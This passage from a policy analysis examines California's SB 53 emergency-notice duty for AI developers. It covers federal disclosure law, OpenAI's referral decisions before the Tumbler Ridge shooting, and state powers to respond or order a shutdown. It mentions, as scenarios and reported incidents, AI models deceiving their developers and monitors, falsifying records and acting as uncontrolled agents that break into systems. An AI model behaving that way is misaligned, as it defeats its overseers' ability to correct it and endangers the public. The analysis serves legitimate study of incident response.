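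The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 makes a firmer but narrower promise. xAI (2026) now says that it "will", rather than "may", give "the relevant authorities" a copy of the incident report within the required deadlines when an incident is reportable by law. The new version no longer mentions law enforcement or choosing an agency that could help prevent the harm. Sending a copy of an incident report is a natural way to satisfy Cal OES, but it is poorly suited to alerting a dispatcher, who needs to know what is happening and where. xAI still says that it monitors for "imminent threats", and it now lists employees and users among its sources of warnings.

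Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework. It said the framework covers how it responds to safety incidents, but the announcement doesn't name an agency or mention urgent notices. Anthropic has kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, records that under this policy Anthropic would notify a government body if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level provides. That notice is triggered by a model's abilities and can come long before anyone is in danger.

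Google DeepMind had a similar commitment in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since replaced. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company aimed to share information with "appropriate government authorities", and possibly other outside organizations, if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated material risk. The commitment had no 24-hour deadline and depended on the model's capability, so a smaller failure that was about to kill someone might not have triggered it.

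Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. It dealt mainly with when Meta would stop developing a dangerous model or withhold it. Because that document and version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework both predate the law, neither is good evidence of what the companies would do under it.

A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so vague wording is legally safer. A company that promised to call a particular FBI office within two hours would risk a fine if it called a different agency or took three hours. A promise to tell "appropriate authorities" is much harder to break. If a developer kept an accurate private call list, it would work as well as a published one in an emergency, but the agencies on it would have no way of knowing that the developer planned to call them.

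## What do AI companies do when a user seems about to hurt someone?

SB 53 normally doesn't require an AI company to warn anyone when a user tells its chatbot that he plans to attack someone. If a user says he will shoot his classmates, for example, he hasn't stolen the model's weights, and the model hasn't escaped its developer's control or deceived the developer. The threat also falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, even if the user goes on to injure more than 50 people, because the model does none of the things listed in that definition.

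These cases are still the best evidence of how AI companies decide whether to call the police. Staff have little time and incomplete information about the danger, and they must choose which agency to contact, as they would with an urgent notice.

### What federal law permits

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, generally prohibits companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from voluntarily disclosing the contents. Section 2702(b)(8) of title 18 of the US Code lets a company give communications to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. Section 2702(c)(4) has a matching exception for account records, such as a user's name and address, and neither provision requires a company to disclose anything.

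| | Emergency disclosure under section 2702 | Urgent notice under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Permits disclosure | Requires disclosure |
| Event | Any emergency | A critical safety incident |
| Danger | Death or serious physical injury | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| What the company must know | Good-faith belief is enough | It must "discover" the risk |
| Timing | The emergency must call for disclosure without delay | Within 24 hours |
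| Recipient | A federal, state or local agency in the United States | An appropriate authority |
| Content | Communications or records relating to the emergency | None specified |

The two laws describe the harm in the same words, but only SB 53 requires the risk to be "imminent". The emergency exception Congress passed in 2001 had a similar limit, "immediate danger", but Congress dropped the word "immediate" for communications the next year. Federal law also requires only a good-faith belief, so a company may be free to share a user's messages before it knows enough for SB 53's 24-hour notice period to start.

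Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots is unsettled. Congress wrote it for services such as email and remote data storage, and part of its protection applies only if the company can't access the data for other purposes, but many AI companies use conversations to train models or look for misuse. They may also be able to rely on the user's consent if their terms of service are clear enough. A cautious company would assume that the act applies and look for an exception.

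### Could an urgent notice include user data?

Many urgent notices would need no user data. If an AI agent is changing the chemical dosing at a water plant, responders need to know which plant, and a customer's chat history would probably not help them. But if someone has made a pathogen with a model's help, the police need that person's name and perhaps the conversation.

The federal exception would usually allow a developer to include both, because an incident that poses an imminent risk of death will almost always be an emergency involving danger of death. But the developer could share only what relates to the emergency, which might be a few messages out of years of conversations.

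The exception is less useful when the danger is abroad, because the Stored Communications Act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local agency in the United States. That definition excludes foreign police forces, as well as private hospitals and water companies. A developer could still tell any of them what was happening, but would need another legal basis for sending them a user's messages. SB 53 can't provide one because a state law can't override a federal prohibition.

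### What California requires of the agency

California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act, in force since 2016, lets companies volunteer data where no other law forbids it. Most of its rules apply to the agency that receives the data. Under section 1546.1 of the Penal Code, a state or local agency that obtains electronic information because of an emergency has three court days to explain the facts behind the emergency to a court and ask for a warrant, an order or approval of the disclosure. If the judge finds there was no emergency, the agency must destroy the information. The agency must also notify the person whose data it obtained, normally within the same period, although a court can delay this.

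A separate rule covers data that a company volunteers. The agency must destroy it within 90 days unless an exception applies, such as a user's consent or a court order allowing the agency to keep it. It isn't clear whether an unsolicited warning in an emergency falls under this rule, the three-day rule or both, so an agency would be safer meeting the earlier deadline.

These duties apply to every state and local agency, including a county health department that has never sought a warrant. They do not apply to the FBI, or to basic subscriber information such as a name, street address or telephone number. Police therefore have less legal work to do when a developer telephones them with a suspect's name and a description of the danger than when it sends the full conversation.

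### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before killing herself. She shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, according to DW. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported about 25 injured.

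OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then decided not to refer it to police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". According to Israel National News's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and some employees urged the company to tell the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided that the posts did not meet the threshold for doing so.

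At the time, OpenAI referred a user to police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). The shooting took place more than seven months after OpenAI banned the suspect. An attack that far away isn't imminent in the ordinary sense, so OpenAI could have applied its test correctly and still missed it. Any rule that depends on imminence, including SB 53's 24-hour notice, has this weakness.

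After police released Van Rootselaar's name, OpenAI discovered that she had gotten around its ban by using a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The company gave information on both accounts to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but only after the attack.

A referral in June might not have prevented the shooting, since local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News. But it might have helped, because officers who had once taken guns out of the house might have taken a report of violent fantasies more seriously than OpenAI's reviewers did.

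OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

### The lawsuits

Victims and their families have sued OpenAI. British Columbia and the local school board also sued the company and Altman in California in September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the duty at the center of the province's case has never been applied to an AI company.

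The closest precedent comes from psychotherapy. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The legislature later limited therapists' liability to serious threats of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI asked federal courts on 7 December to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it has no duty comparable to a therapist's. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

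Those figures help OpenAI show that its model did not simply encourage her. They are less helpful on whether the company should have warned anyone, because 1,800 refused requests give a company a great deal of evidence about a user. It would matter how many of those requests came before the June ban and how many were about violence.

Outsiders can't yet use the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations to judge OpenAI's decision. British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is also contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents (The Canadian Press, October 2026). But shortly before OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss, a federal judge refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

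If the plaintiffs win, AI companies could owe a duty to warn in the cases that SB 53 does not cover. The duty would come from negligence law, so it would apply even without a critical safety incident.

### How OpenAI's referral rules changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria "several months" before her letter of 26 February, after consulting experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. The company now accepts that a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

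It is unclear exactly when the new criteria took effect, and Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer its questions about this. "Several months" suggests that the change came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI already had a rule that would have sent Van Rootselaar's account to the police, but did not apply it to the account, which it had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked OpenAI to reassess whether each message it had flagged in the past year should be referred to the RCMP.

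OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the company's current process. Automated systems scan conversations for signs of harm, and trained staff review what the systems flag, looking at the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. Staff investigate a small number of cases in more detail, using structured criteria to assess the risk, and can consult mental health and behavioral experts. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

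The threshold therefore still includes the word "imminent", but the evidence that reviewers need has changed, and perhaps how much discretion they have. According to Gizmodo's earlier *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, reviewers "can" report an imminent threat, whereas under the April policy the company does so. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for a referral and doesn't explain how staff choose an agency. At the request of Canadian ministers, O'Leary promised to set up direct points of contact with police there, which would at least save staff from searching for a number during an emergency.

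### How often OpenAI contacts the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not give a figure for any earlier quarter, identify the countries or agencies involved, or say how many referrals led to arrests. At more than two a day on average, referrals are now routine for OpenAI, but the total doesn't show whether they were justified or how quickly OpenAI made them. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, but the company has not committed to including referral counts.

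One referral led to an arrest in Brazil. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities accused him of telling ChatGPT, in conversations spread over two months, that he planned to attack police and kill his son, who was eight. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Going through the FBI is consistent with the limits of the federal emergency exception, although OpenAI has not said that this was its reason.

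Agencies can also make emergency requests for data from OpenAI. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests between July and December 2025 and disclosed data in response to one, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. Over the same six months, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests that sought conversation content through legal process, such as a search warrant. The report doesn't explain the difference. Some agencies may have had weak evidence of an emergency, and criminals have obtained data from technology companies by sending fake emergency requests, so a company has reason to check each one carefully. Emergency requests rose to 28 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

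### Anthropic, Google and the 2025 espionage campaign

Google's general policy on government requests allows the company to give an agency information if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent someone from dying or suffering serious physical harm. Its examples include bomb threats and school shootings. Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to disclose personal data when necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Users can't tell from either provision what kind of conversation would lead the company to call the police.

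More is known about how Anthropic responded to the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign, which it detected in mid-September 2025. The targets included government agencies. According to CalMatters' transcript, Kyla Guru told the August hearing that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers used ordinary, publicly available hacking tools, but Claude could run them much faster than people can.

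Anthropic announced the campaign in November 2025. It said it had investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organizations, and coordinating with authorities as it gathered useful intelligence. It did not name the authorities or say which day it first contacted them.

A gradual approach made sense here because nobody's life was known to be in immediate danger, and a partial account would have been less useful to investigators. It would be a poor model for an urgent notice, because a company that took ten days could miss the 24-hour deadline by more than a week unless it called someone at the start. The emergency exception would probably not have covered the spies' messages, so Anthropic would have needed another legal basis for sharing them, such as a warrant or the exception that lets a company protect its own rights and property.

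### Should companies report more users?

The main argument for a lower threshold is that a company may be the only one to see the warning signs. Someone planning an attack may tell a chatbot things that family, teachers and doctors never hear. If the company bans the account and tells nobody, it can no longer see what the person does next unless it finds a new account. A ban alone can achieve little, as Van Rootselaar's second account shows.

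Eby told reporters that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially where they face no consequences for missing them, and called for a national minimum standard. A company has reasons to report too little, since referrals cost money and may drive away users who value privacy, but also to report too much after a highly publicized attack.

One argument against a lower threshold is the number of false alarms. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning an attack. A system that caught 99% of the planners and wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users would flag 495 dangerous people and about 500,000 harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the problem is real because planned attacks are very rare, while violent fiction, dark jokes and questions about the news are common. Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms,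 but more will reach the police if the threshold is lower.

A false alarm can do serious harm. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, who may panic or resist. Someone wrongly reported may lose a job or spend weeks in custody before anyone establishes what the messages meant. OpenAI's referral of the Brazilian farmer may have saved his son's life, but if he wasn't planning to kill the boy, it led to 54 days in detention for a man who posed no such threat. The police had seen only half of the conversation.

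More reporting could also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot, including people it might have persuaded to get help. This effect is hard to measure because those conversations never happen. It would be greatest if users believed that any mention of violence could bring the police.

OpenAI's change of criteria seems a reasonable response to the Tumbler Ridge case. Few people describe a target, a weapon and a date to a chatbot, so a test that required all three would miss many attackers. But the claim that the new criteria would have led OpenAI to refer Van Rootselaar was made with hindsight. To judge the criteria, outsiders would need to know how many of the people OpenAI now refers turn out to be dangerous, and how many later attackers it reviewed but did not refer.

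### Laws that require referrals

Federal law already requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. No general federal law requires providers to report threats to kill. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to direct suicidal users to crisis services, but it doesn't require them to call the police about a user who threatens someone else.

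The European Union goes further. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell police or judicial authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime, or a likely future crime, that threatens someone's life or safety. A company that doesn't know which member state is concerned must tell Europol, the EU's police agency, or the authorities in the country where it is established or has its legal representative. How far a chatbot counts as a hosting service is still open to argument.

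In Canada, the shooting led to calls for new laws. The University of Ottawa's technology law clinic, CIPPIC, argued that Parliament had failed to set clear rules for what AI companies must do when they detect potentially dangerous behavior. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged ministers to bring chatbots under a revived online safety bill. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, opposed that approach.

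The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. According to its *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the bill would create a regulator to issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP that a user may kill or seriously harm someone. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that companies would have to describe any procedures they have for alerting police and publish how often they use them. The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* interprets this as a duty to disclose policies and statistics, but not to report any particular user. That would fall short of the minimum threshold Eby wanted, but companies would have to publish the kind of figures that OpenAI has so far left out.

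Critics concerned about civil liberties think the bill would still lead to more police involvement. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that chatbot companies might have to refer conversations to "crisis intervention services" that could include the RCMP. In the government's milder summary, the chatbot would interrupt the conversation and direct the user to support. In late November, Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended it before a House of Commons committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

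## Could the agency that is told do anything about it?

To act on an urgent notice, an agency needs enough information, someone who can judge it, and the legal power and time to respond. For most of the dangers that SB 53 covers, some agency in California could do a lot to help the people at risk. It could do much less about the model, because no state agency has an express power to order a developer to shut a model down. If someone steals a model's weights, even the developer can't switch off the stolen copy.

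### What responders would need to know

A dispatcher needs an address, a description of the danger and a number to call back. A county health officer would ask which organism is making people sick and where they might have been exposed to it. FBI cyber investigators would want technical evidence, such as the internet addresses the attackers used. SB 53 requires none of this in an urgent notice, so the value of the first call depends largely on what the developer chooses to say.

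The agency that receives the notice can ask for more information, but SB 53 doesn't oblige the developer to answer. Police could seek a search warrant, which California judges can issue electronically at night, but only if officers knew roughly what they were looking for. Arnold and Llerena expect that officials will often learn which details they need only after a serious event, and would therefore give them investigative powers. They would ask a developer, among other things, whether any of the harm is still going on. That is probably the most important question in an emergency, but SB 53 doesn't require the answer even in the 15-day report.

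A developer might see in an activity log that an AI agent changed the settings of a pump at a water utility, but need the utility's operators to explain what the pump does. An agency could help a great deal just by getting the developer's engineers and the operators on the same call, which requires no legal power.

### Who could judge the warning

City police have long experience judging whether a person's threat is credible, but few departments are likely to have anyone who can interpret an AI agent's activity log. Often they wouldn't need to. If a developer reports a chlorine leak at a treatment plant, firefighters can respond without understanding the model that caused it. Deciding how to respond is harder when the only evidence of danger is technical, for example when an engineer says that a model has falsified its records and had access to the plant's controls. A dispatcher might reasonably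 take such a report for a computer fault or a hoax.

Cal-CSIC's staff would understand such a call better. But at the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES gave no figures for the center's staff or budget, didn't describe its overnight staffing, and didn't mention hiring any AI specialists. On the same day, Newsom announced a state AI cyber defense program, which Smart Cities Dive connects with a cyberattack on Suisun City three days earlier. According to OpenAI's witness, the program will focus on finding software vulnerabilities, strengthening networks and responding to incidents. Those skills should help the state repel an attack by an AI agent, but they are less useful for working out why a model is deceiving its developer.

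Much of the help California gets with AI comes from the companies that make it. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that California was one of the first two states to join the company's program of credits and training for governments. The state's security operations center used Anthropic's ordinary models to find 40 vulnerabilities in a short time. After the attacks on water systems, OpenAI had offered officials in several states, including California, up to $1 million in credits for cybersecurity testing. Snow said the two companies offered "a unique capability" for responding to cyber threats, according to CalMatters' transcript.

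This is a sensible way to defend a water district. It would be awkward if one of those companies' own models caused the emergency, because the state might have to rely on the developer's or a competitor's account of how dangerous the model was.

Safeguards on commercial AI models may also prevent their use in a response. Dr. Gleason, who leads the cyber and infrastructure program at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the hearing that Hugging Face had this problem when it investigated the July break-in. Safeguards blocked the leading commercial models from processing the attack data, so Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. A state team could have the same problem while an attack was still under way.

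The number of people on Cal-CSIC's staff would not be enough to show how capable it is. Thomas McClellan of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, called the shortage of qualified people one of the biggest problems for state and local governments. But he said his company's security center needs only 12 or 14 people, because AI reduces billions of events a day to a few cases that need a person's attention. Palo Alto Networks sells such tools, so he has an interest in the claim. Even so, a small team with good software and direct access to a developer's engineers might do better than a large team with neither.

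The FBI has the widest relevant expertise of the likely recipients. Its field offices have cybercrime investigators and a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, so it is suited to incidents involving pathogens or stolen model weights. CISA knows industrial control systems well, although about a third of its staff left in 2025. Neither agency specializes in judging whether a model has become harder to control. Gleason's laboratory has test systems that measure how much an AI model would help someone attack industrial equipment, but it is a research institution, not an emergency service. Arnold and Llerena think that governments will probably have to rely on outside auditors for some of this expertise, and that states will often lack the resources to deal with national security questions at all.

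### Snow's account of the state's readiness

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked how prepared California was for advanced attacks that use AI. Snow replied that the state was better prepared than "a few other states", and that Ohio, Florida and Texas had created organizations modeled on Cal-CSIC. He also said that California was probably targeted more often than any other state and could not become complacent.

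Some of what he described already exists. Cal-CSIC offers any organization in California free checks of its internet-facing systems, and its staff were contacting water districts through the counties. The Department of Technology had launched the second version of the state's cybersecurity plan, CalSecure, on 31 July. Other parts were still to come. Snow said the state "must plan for AI specific incident response", and Cal-CSIC had not finished its procedures for extreme AI incidents.

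Snow's overall assessment is hard to check because he gave no measure of performance. McClellan had just advised the lawmakers to ask how long an organization takes on average to detect an attack and to respond to one, but nobody asked Snow for those figures. He also compared California only with other states, which may all be unprepared for an incident of this kind.

### What police may do in an emergency

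Police normally need a warrant to enter a private building, but they can go in without one if they reasonably believe someone inside needs immediate help. They can arrest a person without a warrant if they have probable cause to believe he has committed a felony, and they can seize a weapon or stop a suspect from destroying evidence. They usually need a warrant to search a computer, unless waiting for one would put someone in danger. California police can also ask a judge at any hour for an order to take firearms from a dangerous person, and can close off an area after a disaster.

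All of this works well against a human attacker. If a developer reports that a user has made a pathogen and plans to release it, police can go to his home, arrest him and keep others away from the material. If he was working alone, the arrest probably ends the danger.

A model may be running on thousands of chips in several states, so seizing one server might not interrupt it. Officers could probably enter a data center without a warrant to save a life, since the rule allowing this depends on the danger and not on the kind of building. But they would not know which machines to turn off, and cutting power to the whole site could disable other customers' systems, possibly including a hospital's.

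The FBI has similar powers of arrest and entry for federal crimes. In 2021, with a court's permission, it also deleted hackers' malicious code from hundreds of privately owned email servers. It might remove an AI agent from computers the agent had broken into in the same way, but it would need a judge's approval and a technique that worked. The FBI might also have trouble saying what crime had occurred if, as Snow said of the summer's incidents, "there was no attacker".

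CISA can warn companies and offer them help, but it has no general power to make a private company disconnect a system. Its emergency directives bind federal civilian agencies.

Health and water agencies have stronger powers in their own fields. A county health officer can order people into isolation or quarantine, and the state water board can order a public water system to correct a danger. But those orders apply to the patients and the utility, not to the company whose model caused the problem.

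### The Governor's emergency powers

The California Emergency Services Act gives the Governor the broadest powers in California, which he can use once he proclaims a state of emergency. Section 8558 of the Government Code defines that term. The version in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 468* (2022) lists possible causes including fire, flood, epidemic, cyberterrorism, a sudden and severe energy shortage, and an electromagnetic pulse attack. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 532* (2018) had added cyberterrorism to the list.

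Section 8558 does not define cyberterrorism. Hackers who used a stolen model to shut down hospitals for political ends would presumably qualify. An AI agent that attacked without being told to fits the term less well, because terrorism normally implies a human purpose. The missing definition probably matters little in practice, since the section's list opens with "conditions such as" and ends with "other conditions". An outbreak caused with a model's help would be an epidemic regardless of the model's role.

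Scale is a more serious limit. A state of emergency requires a disaster or "extreme peril" to people and property within the state. The conditions must be, or be likely to be, beyond the control of any single city or county, and must require the combined forces of a mutual aid region, a group of counties that help one another in emergencies. An epidemic or a simultaneous attack on many water systems could meet that test. One contaminated treatment plant might not, and a model that had deceived its developer but harmed nobody almost certainly would not. For smaller disasters, a city or county can proclaim a local emergency, for which cyberterrorism is also a listed cause.

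The Governor can proclaim a state of emergency before anyone is hurt. Section 8625, as it appears in the California Legislature's *2009 California Government Code* (2009), allows a proclamation for an area "likely to be affected" if the local mayor or county asks for one or the Governor finds that local authority is inadequate. The proclamation takes effect as soon as the Governor issues it in writing. An urgent notice could supply the facts for it if someone passed the notice on to the Governor's office.

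After that, the Governor can do a great deal:

- Under the California Legislature's *Government Code section 8627*, he has "complete authority" over state agencies and may use all of the state's police power in the designated area. In this context, police power means a government's general power to protect health and safety.
- His orders have the force of law at once and lapse when the emergency ends, according to the edition of the act published as Cal OES's *California Emergency Services Act* (2021).
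- He may direct state agencies to prevent threatened damage and help local governments restore essential services, under section 8628 of the California Legislature's *California Government Code*.
- He may commandeer private property or personnel if the state pays their reasonable value, under the California Legislature's *Government Code section 8572*.

He may also suspend certain statutes that would hinder the response. That could remove the doubt about whether Cal OES may send a developer's incident report to local police.

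### Whether anyone could order a shutdown

Taken literally, these powers extend to an AI model. The Governor could order a developer to stop running it, or commandeer a data center and the engineers who know how to turn the model off. Newsom relied on the same act in 2020 for a statewide stay-at-home order, which was much broader than an order to one company about one model would be. In 2021 a state appeals court held that the act allows a Governor to make new rules in an emergency, as well as direct state agencies.

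No Governor has tried this. A developer could argue that the computers were outside the designated area or outside California, or that the order interfered with interstate commerce or with its customers' speech. The act's penalty would not deter a large developer, since disobeying an emergency order is a misdemeanor with a maximum fine of $1,000 or six months in jail. However, a court could enforce the order in other ways.

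The administration doesn't seem to consider its present powers sufficient. In November it recommended that the state gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). But officials may want a power that doesn't depend on proclaiming a state of emergency, so the recommendation doesn't prove that the state's present powers are insufficient.

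Without a proclamation, the state would have to go to court. The Attorney General could ask a judge for a temporary order against a dangerous activity, for instance under public nuisance law. Judges can grant such orders within hours, but the state's lawyers would need evidence they could explain to a judge who might know little about AI, and the developer would hold nearly all of it. The federal government offers no obvious alternative, since Snow told the hearing that it had yet to provide a nationwide framework for catastrophic risks from AI.

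If a model's weights were stolen, ordering the developer to shut down the model would not stop the thieves from using their copy. Gleason told the hearing that a company can't monitor an open-weight model after release or revoke anyone's access to it, and the same is true of a stolen copy. Investigators would have to find the computers the thieves were using, which might be abroad.

### What responders could do without one

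Responders can reduce the harm even if nobody can turn the model off. For the four incidents considered earlier, these are the most useful things the authorities could do in the first day, and what would probably hinder them most.

| Incident | Useful action in the first day | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An uncontrolled agent disrupts a water utility | Warn residents, treat the injured, help operators disconnect the controls and run the plant by hand | Identifying the utility quickly |
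| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Alert hospitals, isolate patients, find the person who made it | Confirming the organism |
| Attackers use stolen weights against hospitals | Warn the next targets, disconnect their systems, send ambulances elsewhere | Time, and the stolen copy |
| A model deceives its monitors, with no known victim | Ask the developer to stop the model and check its customers' systems | Skill and legal power |

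An early warning could achieve the most in the pathogen case. Agencies already have the powers they need, a disease takes time to spread, and doctors treat patients better when they know what to look for. The case is also plausible. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), from September, refers to "multiple instances of apparent attempts" by individuals to create bioweapons with AI products.

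Isolating a water or power system is harder than it sounds. Gleason's laboratory, which works on the computers that control physical equipment, warned in testimony that fixing a flaw in them can require shutting off part of the electric grid for an hour or sending staff to every substation and treatment plant in turn. Blocking an attack at the firewall is quicker, but somebody has to know what to block, and a small water district may have no one on duty who can do it.

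For the deceptive model, any action depends on the developer's cooperation. A developer would usually have good reason to cooperate, since continuing to run a model after an official had warned of a danger to life would hurt the company in any later lawsuit. OpenAI stopped the relevant tests once it understood what had happened at Hugging Face. But in June, its on-call responders had seen no need to stop a test after a security alert. A call from Cal OES might have brought that decision to someone more senior, or it might have changed nothing, because an official who knows less than the engineers can't easily insist that they are wrong.

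### Whether help would come in time

SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours after it discovers the danger to report it, and the agency's response starts only after that report. This may be soon enough for an outbreak, but it may be too late for a cyberattack. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents took roughly 4,000 hacking actions a day, going by figures in a background paper from the California State Assembly. At that rate, agents would take thousands of actions between the developer's discovery and a report made at the deadline.

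McClellan said that an organization is already behind if it takes three days to detect an attack and three more to respond, while attackers need only minutes. Police and firefighters can reach a known address in minutes, but most can do little about a problem on a computer network. Specialists who can help are fewer and usually farther away.

A cyberattack on Suisun City gives some idea of how long expert help can take to arrive. Malicious software struck the city's network at about 5:45 a.m. on Friday, 7 August. The city shut the network down and was soon working with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and Cal OES. But city spokesman Michael Elm said over the weekend that much of the investigation would begin only the next day, when government and private experts arrived, according to KQED's *Suisun City Declares State of Emergency After Cyberattack*. That was at least two days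 after the attack. Nobody's life was known to be in danger, and the experts might well have moved faster in a life-threatening case.

### When the attack hits the recipient

The Suisun City attack also shows that an agency's own systems can be disrupted when a warning comes. The malware affected 911 call routing, police and fire dispatch, and police records. The damage was less severe than Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's description at the August hearing suggested. Elm told KQED that dispatchers could still answer 911 calls throughout, though some of their software stopped working.

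The service kept going because it had a backup. According to Suisun City's *Cybersecurity Incident Updates* (2026), the city's dispatchers took calls through the Solano County dispatch center from the first day, and police officers and firefighters continued to respond. The arrangement was still in place on 22 September, more than six weeks later. Most City Hall departments, however, were closed to the public for weeks.

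The city council declared a local emergency the day after the cyberattack so that it could get outside help quickly and recover its costs. In *Suisan City, California, Responds to Cyber Incident*, Coker (2026) found signs of ransomware but no official confirmation of who was responsible. The city has not said that AI was involved.

A 911 call about Suisun City that weekend would therefore have reached someone, but an email to the police department might not have, because the city's whole network was off. A developer trying to warn the city about an attack by its own model could have had the same problem, since the attack might disable the systems that would carry the warning. The developer would then have needed a second contact, such as the county or the State Warning Center.

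Small cities are especially exposed to cyberattacks. Suisun City has about 30,000 people, and KQED reported that two other cities in the region, Foster City and Pittsburg, had also been attacked earlier in the year. David Wagner, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the station that criminals see such places as "easy prey". An urgent notice about a threat to one of these cities might naturally go to its local police department.

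### When a warning goes no further: the Parkland tip

An agency can get a clear warning weeks ahead and still do nothing. On 5 January 2018, a woman close to Nikolas Cruz told the FBI's national tip line that he owned guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. The FBI did not act on the tip, and on 14 February he killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida.

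Two days later, the FBI admitted that its staff had not followed procedure. They should have treated the call as a possible threat to life and sent it to the Miami field office, but they didn't, and nobody investigated. David Bowdich, then the FBI's deputy director, later told the Senate that, according to an internal review, the call-taker had connected the call with an earlier tip about an online comment, posted under Cruz's name, about becoming "a professional school shooter". The call-taker closed the matter after speaking with a supervisor. The Justice Department later agreed to pay about $127.5 million to settle claims by survivors and victims' families, without admitting fault.

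In November 2017, a caller also warned the local police, the Broward County Sheriff's Office, that Cruz was collecting weapons and could be a future school shooter. A deputy wrote no report and referred the caller to the sheriff of the next county, where he believed Cruz was living. On the day of the attack, mobile phone calls from the school went to the city of Coral Springs, whose staff had to transfer them because the sheriff's office handled police dispatch for Parkland. A state commission that investigated the shooting criticized this arrangement for slowing the response.

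An urgent notice under SB 53 could fail in the same ways. A call-taker might not see that it was urgent, an agency might decide that the danger was outside its territory, or a transfer between dispatch centers might take too long. The recipient has no duty to acknowledge the notice, so the developer might never know that its warning had not been passed on.

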